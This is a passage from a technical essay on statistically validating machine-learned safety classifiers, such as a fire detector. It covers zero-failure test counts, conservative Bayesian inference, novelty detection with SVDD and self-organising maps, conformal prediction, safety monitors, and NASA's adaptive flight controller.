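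With three misses in 5,000 fires, the detector fails the owner's requirement because the one-sided upper limit on its miss rate is 1.55 in 1,000, even though the observed rate of 0.6 in 1,000 looks acceptable. The two-sided interval runs from 0.12 to 1.75 in 1,000. Simpler intervals based on the bell curve are unreliable with so few misses. With no misses, the usual one has zero width, which wrongly implies that the test proved the detector perfect.

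The developer needs to test for false alarms separately, during normal operation, and measure the sample in operating time instead of number of fires. To show with 95% confidence that a detector averages at most one false alarm a year, the developer needs three years of operation without any. Ten detectors could supply that in about four months, but detectors in the same building are exposed to the same steam, so their false alarms may not be independent.

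### Failures too rare to count

Some safety functions have far stricter limits. A common limit for critical aircraft systems is one failure in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence under the zero-failure rule requires about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years on one machine.

Two papers from 1993 explain why this is so hard to avoid. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli model a program that fails on each input with the same small probability p. If it receives K inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). A program that just meets a limit of 10⁻⁹ on the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight runs for an average of about 10 billion hours before it fails. Observing one failure would take an average of 1.1 million years with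 one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Developers usually fix the fault behind each failure and resume testing. Reliability growth models use the record of failures to predict how reliable the latest version is, but testing to the aircraft target would still take too long. Butler and Finelli fitted one of these models to data from six experimental programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft target after 23 repairs, but the last fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

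Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so later repairs take longer to reach and improve the system less. They also warn that a bad repair can do unlimited harm. This is a serious concern for learned classifiers, because retraining one on a missed fire can move the whole decision boundary and create misses elsewhere.

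Slow systems are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day needs 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target, and one that receives an input a month needs 16 days. They set such systems aside because their subject is real-time control, but a fire detector that meets one real fire a year resembles them. If it misses 1 fire in 1,000, it misses one in 1,000 years, or about 10⁻⁷ fires an hour. A computer can replay recordings of 2,995 fires in minutes, so testers need not wait for that many in the plant. Making the recordings would take 300 days at ten test fires a day, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about eight years.

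According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, while another recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

### Can other evidence fill the gap?

Littlewood and Strigini prefer to express what a clean test shows as a probability about the future. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure. The probability of another t hours without one is:

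t₀ / (t + t₀)

After a period of testing without failure, the probability of surviving an equally long further period is one half. A thousand failure-free hours therefore support a 50% chance of surviving a thousand more, and supporting the same chance for a billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants a 50% chance of surviving a million must already believe, before testing, that the chance is roughly that high.

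Littlewood and Strigini examine the evidence that might justify confidence in a system. One source is the developers' record. If a method has produced n adequate systems out of n, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the probability that the next is adequate is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next system is inadequate. Building two versions separately gives limited extra assurance, because an input that causes one version to fail is often difficult for the other. Proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a formal description that may not match the real world. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining these sources raises confidence, but not dramatically.

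In a follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had argued only that every kind of evidence has a limit, which depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can afford. By that standard, the fire detector's 1 in 1,000 is expensive but feasible to demonstrate. Its developer still needs to know whether earlier evidence can reduce the number of test fires needed.

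### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to all possible miss rates, and updates it with the test results. Few engineers could justify a complete prior. Statisticians often pick a convenient one, such as the uniform prior, which treats every miss rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Zhao and colleagues warn in their vehicle study that such choices add unjustified assumptions, which can dominate the result when a test contains few or no failures.

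With conservative Bayesian inference, engineers need to state only the prior beliefs they can support. For example, they might be 90% confident, before the test, that a fire detector misses at most 1 fire in 10,000. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

For a test without misses, the worst prior has only two possible miss rates. The 90% sits at exactly 1 in 10,000, the highest rate the statement permits, where a clean test is least likely. The other 10% sits just above the owner's limit of 1 in 1,000, where a bad detector is hardest to expose. With θ for the prior confidence, ε for 1 in 10,000 and p for 1 in 1,000, the confidence after n clean fires is:

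θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The number of clean fires needed to reach 95% depends heavily on θ:

| Confidence before the test that the detector misses at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean fires needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 70% | 2,329 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | none |

When the engineers' prior confidence is below about 56%, the method requires more fires than the 2,995 of the classical test, which ignores prior belief and answers a different question. At 90%, it requires 830, less than a third as many. But if the engineers' confidence should have been 70%, those 830 fires are barely a third of what they need. The last row shows a further danger, since engineers who are confident enough at the start can skip the test altogether.

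*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to learned classifiers. It divides a classifier's error into three parts and connects each with stages of development. The first part is unavoidable because the same readings can come from a fire or a steam leak, and its size depends on what data the developer decides to collect. The second arises because the network design limits how good the best available rule can be, and the third because training may fail to find that rule. Good work at every stage should give engineers some confidence in the result, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the problem of expressing that confidence as a number remains largely unsolved.

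They illustrate only one source of a number, robustness verification. They draw the possible inputs as a line, mark the test inputs on it, and shade the stretch around each one where a verifier has proved that the decision stays the same. If every point in a shaded stretch has the same correct label as its test input, and inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere on the line, the error rate is at most the unshaded share, ε. The engineers then choose θ to reflect their doubts about those assumptions and about the verifier.

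This works with one feature but not with 20, where the proved regions around 3,000 test fires fill almost none of the input space and ε would be practically 1. To get a useful figure, the developer would have to know where in that space real fires fall, which is what most of the test fires are used to find out.

Conventional safeguards may be a better source for the prior. Zhao and colleagues point out that self-driving cars can include simple subsystems that engineers can verify without dealing with machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. A plain heat alarm as a backup to the fire detector would support a prior for the two together, at least for fires that produce heat, but it would add little for a smouldering cable.

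After a single miss, the worst prior puts the 90% at the lowest miss rate the engineers consider possible, where a miss is very unlikely. If they can justify a floor of 1 in a million for that rate, the number of fires needed rises from 830 to about 7,660. Without a floor, the worst prior puts the 90% on a perfect detector. The miss rules out a perfect detector, so no number of further successes can restore any confidence.

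Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, defend results of this kind. They argue that an assessor who finds zero confidence too harsh has not supplied evidence strong enough to exclude the bad possibilities. With a uniform prior, an assessor needs 4,602 demands without a failure to claim a 99% chance of handling the next 46 correctly. When they kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and took the worst prior that fits them, the requirement rose to 46,861. Most of that tenfold difference comes from the shape of the prior within the ranges, which the assessor had no evidence for.

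### What can spoil the count

The number 2,995 is right only if the fires are fresh, independent, correctly labelled, real and typical of the plant.

The easiest mistake is to reuse the test fires. If the developer tries 20 unrelated detectors, each exactly at the owner's limit, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Dividing δ by 20 corrects for this and raises the requirement to 5,989 fires. No such correction is available once she retrains the detector on the fires it missed, because those fires are then training data. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the earlier failures in the count and assume that the repair achieved nothing than to start the count again. With the uniform prior, one failure then raises the required total from 4,602 demands to 9,229.

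It is less clear how much reuse distorts results in practice. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for two collections of photographs that researchers had used for years, following the original procedures closely. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and 11 to 14 on the other. But the classifiers that did best on the old test sets also tended to do best on the new ones, which suggests that the new photographs were slightly harder and that reuse was not the main cause. This gives little reassurance for a safety case, because a careful attempt to repeat the same test still produced a very different error rate.

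Fires may also be correlated. Suppose the fires are tested in sequence and, after missing one, the detector misses the next with probability λ instead of p, perhaps because both fires use the same damp fuel. Misses then cluster, so a detector with the same average miss rate has longer runs without a miss. The number of fires needed is roughly 3/[p(1 − λ)], which is 6,000 if λ is 0.5 and 30,000 if λ is 0.9. A clean test provides no estimate of λ because it contains no misses.

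Researchers have changed their minds about how much dependence between tests matters. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues' framework described the effect as believed to be negligible when failures are rare, but called for further study. Salako and Muhammad cite later work showing that small departures from independence can have a significant effect. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the conservative method to tests that may be correlated. The assessor states how confident she is that the tests are independent, positively correlated or negatively correlated, and the theorem gives the lowest confidence in the software's reliability consistent with those beliefs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) also covers tests with failures, and its worst-case priors depend on whether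 any failures were consecutive.

Labels can be wrong in either direction. If the fuel never ignited but the recording is labelled "fire", a correct answer counts as a miss, and a good detector fails the test. The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the labels came from an older alarm that overlooked 1% of fires, and the new detector learned to overlook the same ones. Those recordings are labelled "no fire", so the test shows no misses, although the true miss rate is ten times the limit of 0.1%. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average in ten widely used test sets. An error rate of that size would far exceed the limit, so somebody has to check the fire labels against an independent record, such as video of each burn.

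Simulation makes it practical to run very large numbers of tests. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion. But Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that once testing is plentiful, the main doubt is whether the test equipment and the source of the right answers are trustworthy. For example, if engineers are 90% sure that a fire simulator is realistic, and its results would mean nothing otherwise, no number of simulated fires can by itself justify more than 90% confidence.

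The mix of fires at the site may also differ from the mix in the test. Suppose that the 2,995 test fires included 60 smouldering cables and the detector caught them all. For smouldering cables alone, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 4.9%. In a tunnel where four fires in five start that way, the test cannot rule out an overall miss rate of nearly 4%, about 40 times the owner's limit. One remedy is to test the detector on fires in the proportions expected at the site. For other kinds of system, even small changes in the input can matter. In a 2025 study, Stanovsky and colleagues found that leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests in 5% to 20% of cases after minor changes of wording.

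### A certificate from random disturbances

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes a statistical certificate for neural networks that needs no access to their internal workings. In the first stage, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the network must tolerate. Levy and Perl insist that this is a decision about values, to be made openly before any testing. In the second stage, the developer estimates the failure probability with two existing tools, RoMA and its extension gRoMA.

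RoMA makes many randomly altered versions of one input, each within the permitted range, and records the network's highest score for any wrong class on each version. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and tries transforming them if they do not. If the fit is good enough, it uses the curve to calculate how often this score would exceed a chosen threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of correctly classified inputs from one class, averages the results, and adds an error margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

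Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with a car's automatic emergency braking. They divide the permitted failure probability among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. The same arithmetic could apply to a fire detector. If dust affects 10% of fires and may cause at most 4 misses per 1,000 of those, it accounts for up to 0.4 of the 1 miss per 1,000 fires that the owner permits, leaving 0.6 for all other causes. The braking example includes no measured failure rates. Levy and Perl call it a proof of concept and list validation on a real system as a priority for future work.

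The cited measurements come from earlier studies of RoMA. On small collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, its estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. For a language model given text with random typing errors, RoMA estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94% in two cases where the true values were 94.61% and 93.84%. That accuracy is good for many purposes, but the braking example has a target of 10⁻⁹ an hour, and an error of one percentage point is ten million times larger than 10⁻⁹.

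RoMA can report tiny probabilities only by extending the bell curve far beyond its data. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a threshold about six standard deviations above the average score, and a sample of 1,000 disturbances will almost certainly contain no score that high. If 1 disturbance in 10,000 triggered a separate kind of failure, a sample of 1,000 would miss it nine times out of ten and could still fit the curve well. Levy and Perl acknowledge among their threats to validity that sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so lead to an unsafe system being certified.

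They also acknowledge that the formal guarantee fails when the scores do not fit the curve. The developer must then either count every case, which is rarely possible, or narrow the range of disturbances until the scores fit. Narrowing the range is honest if the certificate names the excluded conditions, but those conditions will still occur in the plant.

Hoeffding's inequality has been described as notoriously conservative. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, it requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ sampled inputs, while the zero-failure rule requires 4.6 billion trials without a failure. For the fire detector, a margin of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence requires about 1.5 million fires, compared with 2,995 under the zero-failure rule.

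A more basic reason for the plant owner to prefer the plain count is that gRoMA's average leaves out inputs the network already gets wrong, such as a smouldering cable that the detector misses every time. gRoMA measures only how well correct decisions withstand disturbance.

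## Checks made while the classifier is running

Detecting all 2,995 test fires gives the plant owner evidence only about fires like those in the test. If dust builds up on a smoke sensor, or the plant starts to store lithium batteries, the detector is working in untested conditions, but its "no fire" output looks the same as before. A separate check therefore has to run alongside the detector and compare its current readings with those from the test.

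### Unfamiliar readings and ambiguous ones

Bishop (1994) wrote in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* that neural networks had made limited progress in many industries because developers could not easily show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. He identified inputs that differ significantly from the training data as an important source of error. He proposed measuring the novelty of each input and rejecting those that fall where training data are sparse. He tested the measure on a network that monitored oil flow in multiphase pipelines, which carry oil mixed with gas or water.

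Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, describes a "reject option" for networks whose outputs represent probabilities. If the highest class probability is below some threshold, the system passes the case to a human expert instead of making a decision. This catches ambiguous inputs, where the classes overlap, but not unfamiliar ones, so the classifier's own confidence cannot replace a measure of how unfamiliar an input is.

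For example, suppose temperature readings average 2 in normal running and 5 in a fire, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two classes are equally common in the training data. Bishop's formula then gives the probability of fire at temperature t as 1/(1 + e^(10.5 − 3t)). At t = 3.5 the probability is 50%, so the reject option applies. If a loose wire makes the sensor read −5, the formula gives a probability of about 1 in 100 billion. This is a near-certain result of no fire, although the reading is seven standard deviations below the normal average and contains no information about the room.

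### Safety bags

A novelty detector checks a classifier's inputs. IEC 61508 also describes a "safety bag", an independent monitor that keeps a system's outputs within safe limits without checking that they are the best ones. *Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety*, a guide from the consultancy Risknowlogy, describes a similar device called a "diverse monitor". Engineers write it from a separate specification and in a different programming language, and it can block an unsafe command or force a safe state. The guide describes it as running on the same computer as the main program, so a hardware fault could disable both.

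Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that developers should often stop trying to prove the learned part safe and put it inside a safety bag instead. They distinguish between monitoring the outputs and monitoring the state of the plant. An output monitor discards any command that breaks its rules, including commands that would have worked better than the conventional ones. A state monitor waits to see what the commands do and intervenes at the last possible moment, so it suits systems that change slowly. If the monitor and a conventional controller together have to keep the plant safe, the safety case needs three claims:

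1. The monitor detects that the plant has left its defined bounds, and hands over control before the plant becomes unsafe.
2. The conventional controller can then keep the plant safe.
3. Neither the learned part nor the monitor can stop the conventional controller from doing so.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides a ready-made argument for a monitor of this kind around a machine-learning component.

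The approach suits a controller better than the fire detector, because a monitor of the detector's outputs cannot recognise a wrong "no fire". The bag has to monitor the room, most obviously with a conventional heat alarm that sounds at 70 °C. The third claim is then easy to support, because the alarm can have its own sensor, battery and siren. But the first claim fails for a smouldering cable, which may fill a tunnel with carbon monoxide long before the air reaches 70 °C. Winther and Fredriksen say that an independent safety function makes the AI's mistakes a problem of reliability instead of safety, but this is true only for hazards that the safety function can detect in time.

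### Support vector data description

Bishop's proposal requires some way to mark out the region where training data are plentiful. Support vector data description (SVDD), which David Tax and Robert Duin developed, does this by enclosing the data in the smallest possible sphere. Carlevaro and Mongelli, in *A New SVDD Approach to Reliable and Explainable AI*, set out the derivation. Let a be the centre of the sphere, R its radius, and x₁ to x_N the recordings. A few odd recordings could make the sphere much too large, so each recording may lie outside at a penalty. The problem is to minimise

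R² + C·Σξ_i, subject to |x_i − a|² ≤ R² + ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

Here ξ_i measures how far recording i lies outside, and C sets the price of leaving it there. The standard method for such problems attaches a weight α_i to each recording's constraint. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

Σα_i = 1, a = Σα_i·x_i, 0 ≤ α_i ≤ C

The centre is therefore a weighted average of the recordings. Recordings inside the sphere have a weight of zero, those on its surface have a weight between 0 and C, and those outside have a weight of C. Only the recordings with a positive weight, called support vectors as in an ordinary SVM, affect the result. The weights add up to 1, so at most 1/C recordings can lie outside the sphere. With 10,000 recordings and C = 0.01, that is at most 100 recordings, or 1%.

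A plain sphere is a poor fit if normal running has several modes, such as day shift, night shift and cleaning. The developer can replace every product of two recordings in the calculation with a kernel, and the sphere in the kernel's space then becomes a curved region, possibly in several pieces, in the original one. With the Gaussian kernel K(x, z) = e^(−a·d²), where a now controls how fast similarity fades and d is the distance between x and z, the test for a new reading z is simple:

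accept z if Σα_i·K(x_i, z) ≥ T

T is the value of the same sum at any support vector on the surface. The sum is a weighted count of similar recordings, so the test rejects readings with too few recordings nearby, as Bishop asked.

An SVDD can guard against the failure of the SVM that stopped reporting fires at high temperatures. That SVM had learned from normal readings at 1 and 3 and a fire at 5, and it reported no fire at 7. An SVDD trained on the same three readings, with a = 0.25 and none left outside, gives them weights of 0.41, 0.18 and 0.41, and T is 0.48. It accepts a reading of 4, where the sum is 0.50, because the sum is above T. At 7 the sum is only 0.15, so the SVDD rejects the reading and the system need not rely on the SVM's answer.

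The result depends heavily on the kernel. With a = 1, T falls to 0.34 but the sum at 4 falls to 0.24, so the SVDD rejects a reading that lies between two of the recordings. Carlevaro and Mongelli explain that a kernel that is too narrow turns too many recordings into support vectors and fits them too closely, while one that is too wide produces little more than a plain sphere. They try a grid of settings and keep the one that best combines a low error rate with a radius close to 1.

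### Missed novelties and false rejections

A larger sphere rejects fewer normal readings but accepts more unfamiliar ones. The table gives the calculated share of readings from a faulty sensor that a sphere would wrongly accept in an idealised fire detector. The detector's 20 features vary independently in normal running, and each follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation.

| Normal readings rejected | Faults missed if one sensor is off by 3 standard deviations | Faults missed if it is off by 5 |
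|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 64% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 84% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 54% |

Even the last row would mean frequent false rejections, because a detector that takes 3.15 million readings a year would reject about nine normal readings a day. The developer could wait for several rejections in a row before acting, but a cloud of steam affects consecutive readings, and waiting would delay the response to a fire.

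The miss rates are high because the sphere adds up the variation in all 20 features, so ordinary variation in 19 of them hides a fault in the other. A separate range for each sensor does better here. If 20 such ranges together reject 1 normal reading in 20, they miss 48% of the smaller faults and 2% of the larger ones. But if every sensor drifts by one standard deviation, perhaps because the whole building is dustier, the ranges miss 64% of readings and the sphere only 22%. The two checks therefore work well together, and the ranges need almost no computation. The edition of the standard that IEC replaced in 2010 already listed range and plausibility checks for ordinary software under "defensive programming" (IEC, 2000).

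### Distance from a self-organising map

A self-organising map can serve the same purpose without a second model. The quantisation error is an average distance over many readings, but the distance for a single reading shows how far that reading is from anything the map has learned.

Suppose engineers train a map on readings from a healthy aircraft engine in cruise, using four features: exhaust temperature, fuel flow, shaft speed and vibration. They rescale each feature by its usual variation and find that readings normally lie within 1 unit of the nearest prototype. A later reading differs from its nearest prototype by 2.0 in temperature, 1.0 in fuel flow, 0 in shaft speed and 0.2 in vibration. Its distance is √(4 + 1 + 0 + 0.04), or about 2.2, so the monitor flags it. Temperature accounts for 79% of the squared distance and fuel flow for most of the rest. An engine that runs hotter and burns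 more fuel at the same speed may have a worn compressor, so the mechanic can check that first. An SVDD with a Gaussian kernel does not directly show how much each feature contributes.

The engineers still have to decide what counts as normal. A map trained only on cruise data will flag every take-off. If they keep retraining the map on recent flights, its prototypes will shift as the engine deteriorates, and the distance will stay small.

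A weakness specific to maps is that some prototypes may have no recordings. A reading near one of these looks familiar even though nothing like it was recorded, so the developer should ignore such prototypes when she measures the distance. She should also set a separate distance limit for each prototype, because readings normally lie further from their prototypes where the data is sparse than where it is crowded.

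### Conformal prediction

The fire detector and both monitors each need a threshold. Conformal prediction chooses thresholds using a calibration set of labelled examples kept back for this purpose. Its guarantee holds for any type of classifier.

Suppose the detector gives each reading a fire score from 0 to 1, and the developer has 19 calibration fires. For each one she calculates how badly it fits the class "fire", as 1 minus its fire score. In order, the results are:

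0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.35, 0.48, 0.71

To recognise 90% of fires, she multiplies 0.9 by 20, one more than the 19 calibration fires, and takes the 18th value, 0.48. The detector then treats a reading as a possible fire if its value is at most 0.48, meaning its fire score is at least 0.52.

If the next fire comes from the same source as the other 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 are ranked by value. In 18 of those places its value is no higher than the threshold, so the detector recognises it with at least 90% probability. This guarantee requires the 20 fires to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. Independent fires from one source are exchangeable, but fires recorded before and after a sensor has aged are not.

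The developer can set a threshold for "no fire" in the same way. If readings with a fire score of up to 0.60 qualify as "no fire", a score of 0.55 qualifies for both classes and the detector reports an ambiguous result. If the limit is 0.30, a score of 0.40 qualifies for neither class, which suggests an unfamiliar reading.

For the owner's limit of 1 in 1,000, the smallest possible calibration set has 999 fires, and the threshold is the score of the worst-fitting fire. But the guarantee is an average over all kinds of fire and over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn. The detector could therefore miss every smouldering cable if they make up fewer than 1 fire in 1,000. With 999 calibration fires and a continuous score, the probability that the owner's particular detector misses more than 1 fire in 1,000 is 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or 37%. To reduce that to 5%, the developer needs 2,995 calibration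 fires, the same number as in the test without a miss.

Although the numbers are equal, testing and calibration differ in practice. A test examines a threshold that the developer has already fixed, and the detector can fail it. Calibration lowers the threshold until the detector catches even the lowest-scoring calibration fire, so it always succeeds, but the lower threshold causes more false alarms. If one smouldering cable has a fire score of 0.02, the detector has to sound at 0.02, and steam will set it off repeatedly.

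Conformal prediction can set the limit for a novelty detector, but it cannot by itself show that conditions still hold, because its guarantee is valid only if they do. If the developer measures the distance from the map for 999 normal readings and flags anything beyond the largest, the detector will on average flag at most 1 in 1,000 normal readings, provided that the readings are exchangeable. Readings taken ten seconds apart are not exchangeable, so the developer should spread the 999 over months.

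### Safety regions

Researchers in Italy and Spain have used SVDD and SVMs to draw a region of inputs that contains almost no unsafe cases. The system relies on the classifier's answer for inputs inside the region and takes precautions for those outside it. The researchers' guarantees concern different probabilities, and the difference is large for rare events such as fires.

Carlevaro and Mongelli start from a version of SVDD, also by Tax and Duin, that encloses one class while excluding labelled examples of another. They then shrink the region by one of two methods. The simpler method reduces the radius in small steps until the share of wrong-class examples inside the region falls below a set level. The other repeatedly trains a new SVDD on the points inside the current region, so the shape can change as well as the size.

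They tried both on DNS tunnelling, in which an intruder hides data in the requests that computers send to look up internet addresses. The 12 features describe the sizes and timing of the requests and answers. With 3,000 examples for training and 2,000 for testing, the results were:

| | Reducing the radius | Retraining repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless traffic inside the tunnelling region | 1.08% | 0.79% |
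| Share of the region's contents that was tunnelling | 80.2% | 84.7% |
| Support vectors | 61 | 31 |
| Rounds needed | 7 | 4 |

Carlevaro and Mongelli aim for "zero statistical error", by which they mean zero error measured on the available data, not a logical certainty. This also assumes that the data in service come from the same source as before, which they consider reasonable for their traffic because it came from one server over one week. Even then, the figures above are not zero. If 0.79% of fires fell inside the fire detector's "no fire" region, the detector would miss nearly eight times as many fires as the owner allows. The shrinking procedure also uses the test set after every round, so a developer would need new examples of fires to measure the final miss rate.

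The method did reach zero on a simpler problem, the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard mathematical example. The task was to predict whether the system would settle down from a given starting point, using 300,000 simulated points. No unstable point fell inside the region, but the method rejected about 5% by the measure Carlevaro and Mongelli used. The equations contain no noise and never change, so this is close to the best case for any such method.

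Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, in *Exact characterization of ε-Safe Decision Regions for exponential family distributions* (2025), ask for more. Their ε-safe decision region contains only inputs for which the probability of being safe is at least 1 − ε, so the limit applies at each input and not just on average. Write f(x|S) and f(x|U) for how densely safe and unsafe cases occur around x, and p for the overall share of safe cases. By Bayes' theorem, x belongs to the region if

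f(x|S)/f(x|U) ≥ [(1 − ε)/ε]·[(1 − p)/p]

The left side depends only on the data around x, and the right side only on ε and p. Changing ε or p therefore moves the boundary to another level of the same function. Carlevaro and colleagues prove this for data from exponential-family distributions, which include the normal distribution.

When a hazard is rare, the formula can include readings in the region even if they are far more typical of the hazard than of normal running. Let "safe" mean no fire and ε be 0.001. If 1 recording in 10 is a fire, a reading belongs to the region only if it is at least 111 times as typical of normal running as of a fire. But in the plant, only about 1 reading in 100,000 comes from a fire. The limit on the right then falls to 0.01, so the region includes readings up to 100 times more typical of a fire than of normal running. Each of those readings still has at least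 a 99.9% probability of being safe because fires are so rare, but a detector that ignored them would miss many fires. Bishop's 1995 paper gives the usual solution, which is to weight the two errors by how serious each one is before making the decision.

The true densities are unknown, so Carlevaro and colleagues approximate the region with the Multi Cost SVM. An ordinary weighted SVM penalises errors on safe examples by 1 − τ and errors on unsafe ones by τ, so changing τ tilts the boundary. The Multi Cost SVM trains with several values of τ at once, giving all the boundaries the same direction but separate offsets. In tests on 10,000 artificial examples, the direction became stable with about ten values of τ, whether 5% or 95% of the examples were safe. After training, the developer discards the offsets and uses calibration data to choose a new one.

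One rule for choosing the offset carries a proof. With confidence 1 − δ, it guarantees that

Pr(the case is unsafe and lies inside the region) ≤ ε

This is a joint probability, not a miss rate. If 1 case in 10 is a fire and ε is 0.001, the detector can miss up to 1 fire in 100 and still satisfy the bound. With 10,000 calibration recordings and δ = 0.05, the rule allows four fires inside the region. If the calibration set contains four fires or fewer, every possible reading counts as safe under the rule, and the detector never sounds. The guarantee still holds, because fires are then so rare that missing all of them barely affects the joint probability. The developer can avoid this problem by calibrating on fires alone, so that ε limits the miss rate itself. She again needs 2,995 recordings, now all of fires.

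The published accuracy figures come from another rule, which sets the offset by a weighted optimisation and controls the error only approximately. Carlevaro and colleagues drew two classes from two-dimensional normal distributions and set a limit of 5% on the share of unsafe points classified as safe. The rates were 0% with a linear kernel, 0.2% with a quadratic one and 0.9% with a cubic one, compared with 0.9% for the exact region. All are well below the limit, but the theory holds exactly for these data. The researchers describe their work as mainly theoretical and list the need for good, independent data from one source among its limitations.

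### When the monitor and the classifier fail together

A monitor reduces missed fires only if it reacts to the fires that the classifier misses:

system miss rate = classifier's miss rate × share of those misses on which the monitor stays silent

Suppose the classifier misses 1 fire in 100 and the monitor gives no warning in about 1 fire in 10. If these failures were independent, both would occur in about 1 fire in 1,000, which would satisfy the owner. But there is good reason to expect that they are not independent. A classifier trained on many steam leaks can mistake a smouldering cable for a steam leak if the readings are similar. A novelty detector may also fail to flag those readings because they resemble the training data.

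Out of 10,000 fires, let 200 be smouldering cables, and let the two failures be independent within each kind of fire:

| | Smouldering cables | Other fires | All fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fires | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Missed by the classifier | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Share on which the monitor stays silent | 90% | 8% | 9.6% |
| Missed by both | 81 | 0.8 | 82 |

The monitor catches only 18 of the classifier's 100 misses in 10,000 fires, so the system misses 82, more than eight times the owner's limit. If the two missed fires independently, their miss rates of 1% and 9.6% would multiply to give just under 10 system misses. If the developer retrains the classifier and removes the 10 misses among other fires, the monitor will catch 9 of the remaining 90, and the share it catches will fall from 18% to 10% even though the classifier has improved.

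If nobody burned a battery in the test chamber, the readings from a battery fire may be far from every recording, and a novelty detector can flag the fire even though neither testing nor inspection covered it. This helps only if the flag gets a prompt response. An engineer might not read a fault message from Saturday night until Monday, so a rejected reading should raise an alarm or bring someone to look.

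A monitor that works differently from the classifier is more likely to fail on different fires. A novelty detector that uses the same 20 features as the classifier will also miss any fire that those features don't reveal, while a camera or an air-sampling pipe in the cable tunnel could detect smoke that the original sensors never register. The developer still has to measure how often the monitor and the classifier miss the same fires. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 9 in 10 of the classifier's misses, she has to test it on 29 fires that the classifier missed, and the monitor has to catch them all. A classifier that misses 1 fire in 100 produces 29 misses in about 2,900 fires, so this test takes almost as many fires as testing the complete system.

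## Simulator and flight tests of a self-organising network

Passing a test on 2,995 fires is poor evidence for a detector that keeps learning afterwards, because learning changes the program that was tested. NASA had this problem with its Intelligent Flight Control System, which first flew on a modified F-15 fighter in 1999. NASA designed the system to keep a damaged aircraft controllable by learning in flight how the damage had changed the aircraft. It learned using a relative of the self-organising map. Researchers at West Virginia University looked for evidence that would still hold while the network changed.

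### The parts of the system

A flight controller has to account for how the aircraft responds to its controls. Engineers describe this response with stability and control derivatives, numbers such as how strongly the nose pitches when the tail surfaces move by one degree. If half an aileron breaks off, some of the derivatives change, and a controller that still uses the old values gives the wrong commands.

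Williams, in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, describes the version that NASA flew in 2003. It had five main parts:

1. A pre-trained neural network, which no longer learned, supplied the derivatives of the undamaged aircraft for the current speed, airflow angles and control positions. It replaced a large set of tables and needed little memory.
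2. A parameter estimator calculated the derivatives afresh from the aircraft's motion and subtracted the pre-trained values. It also marked each estimate as valid or invalid.
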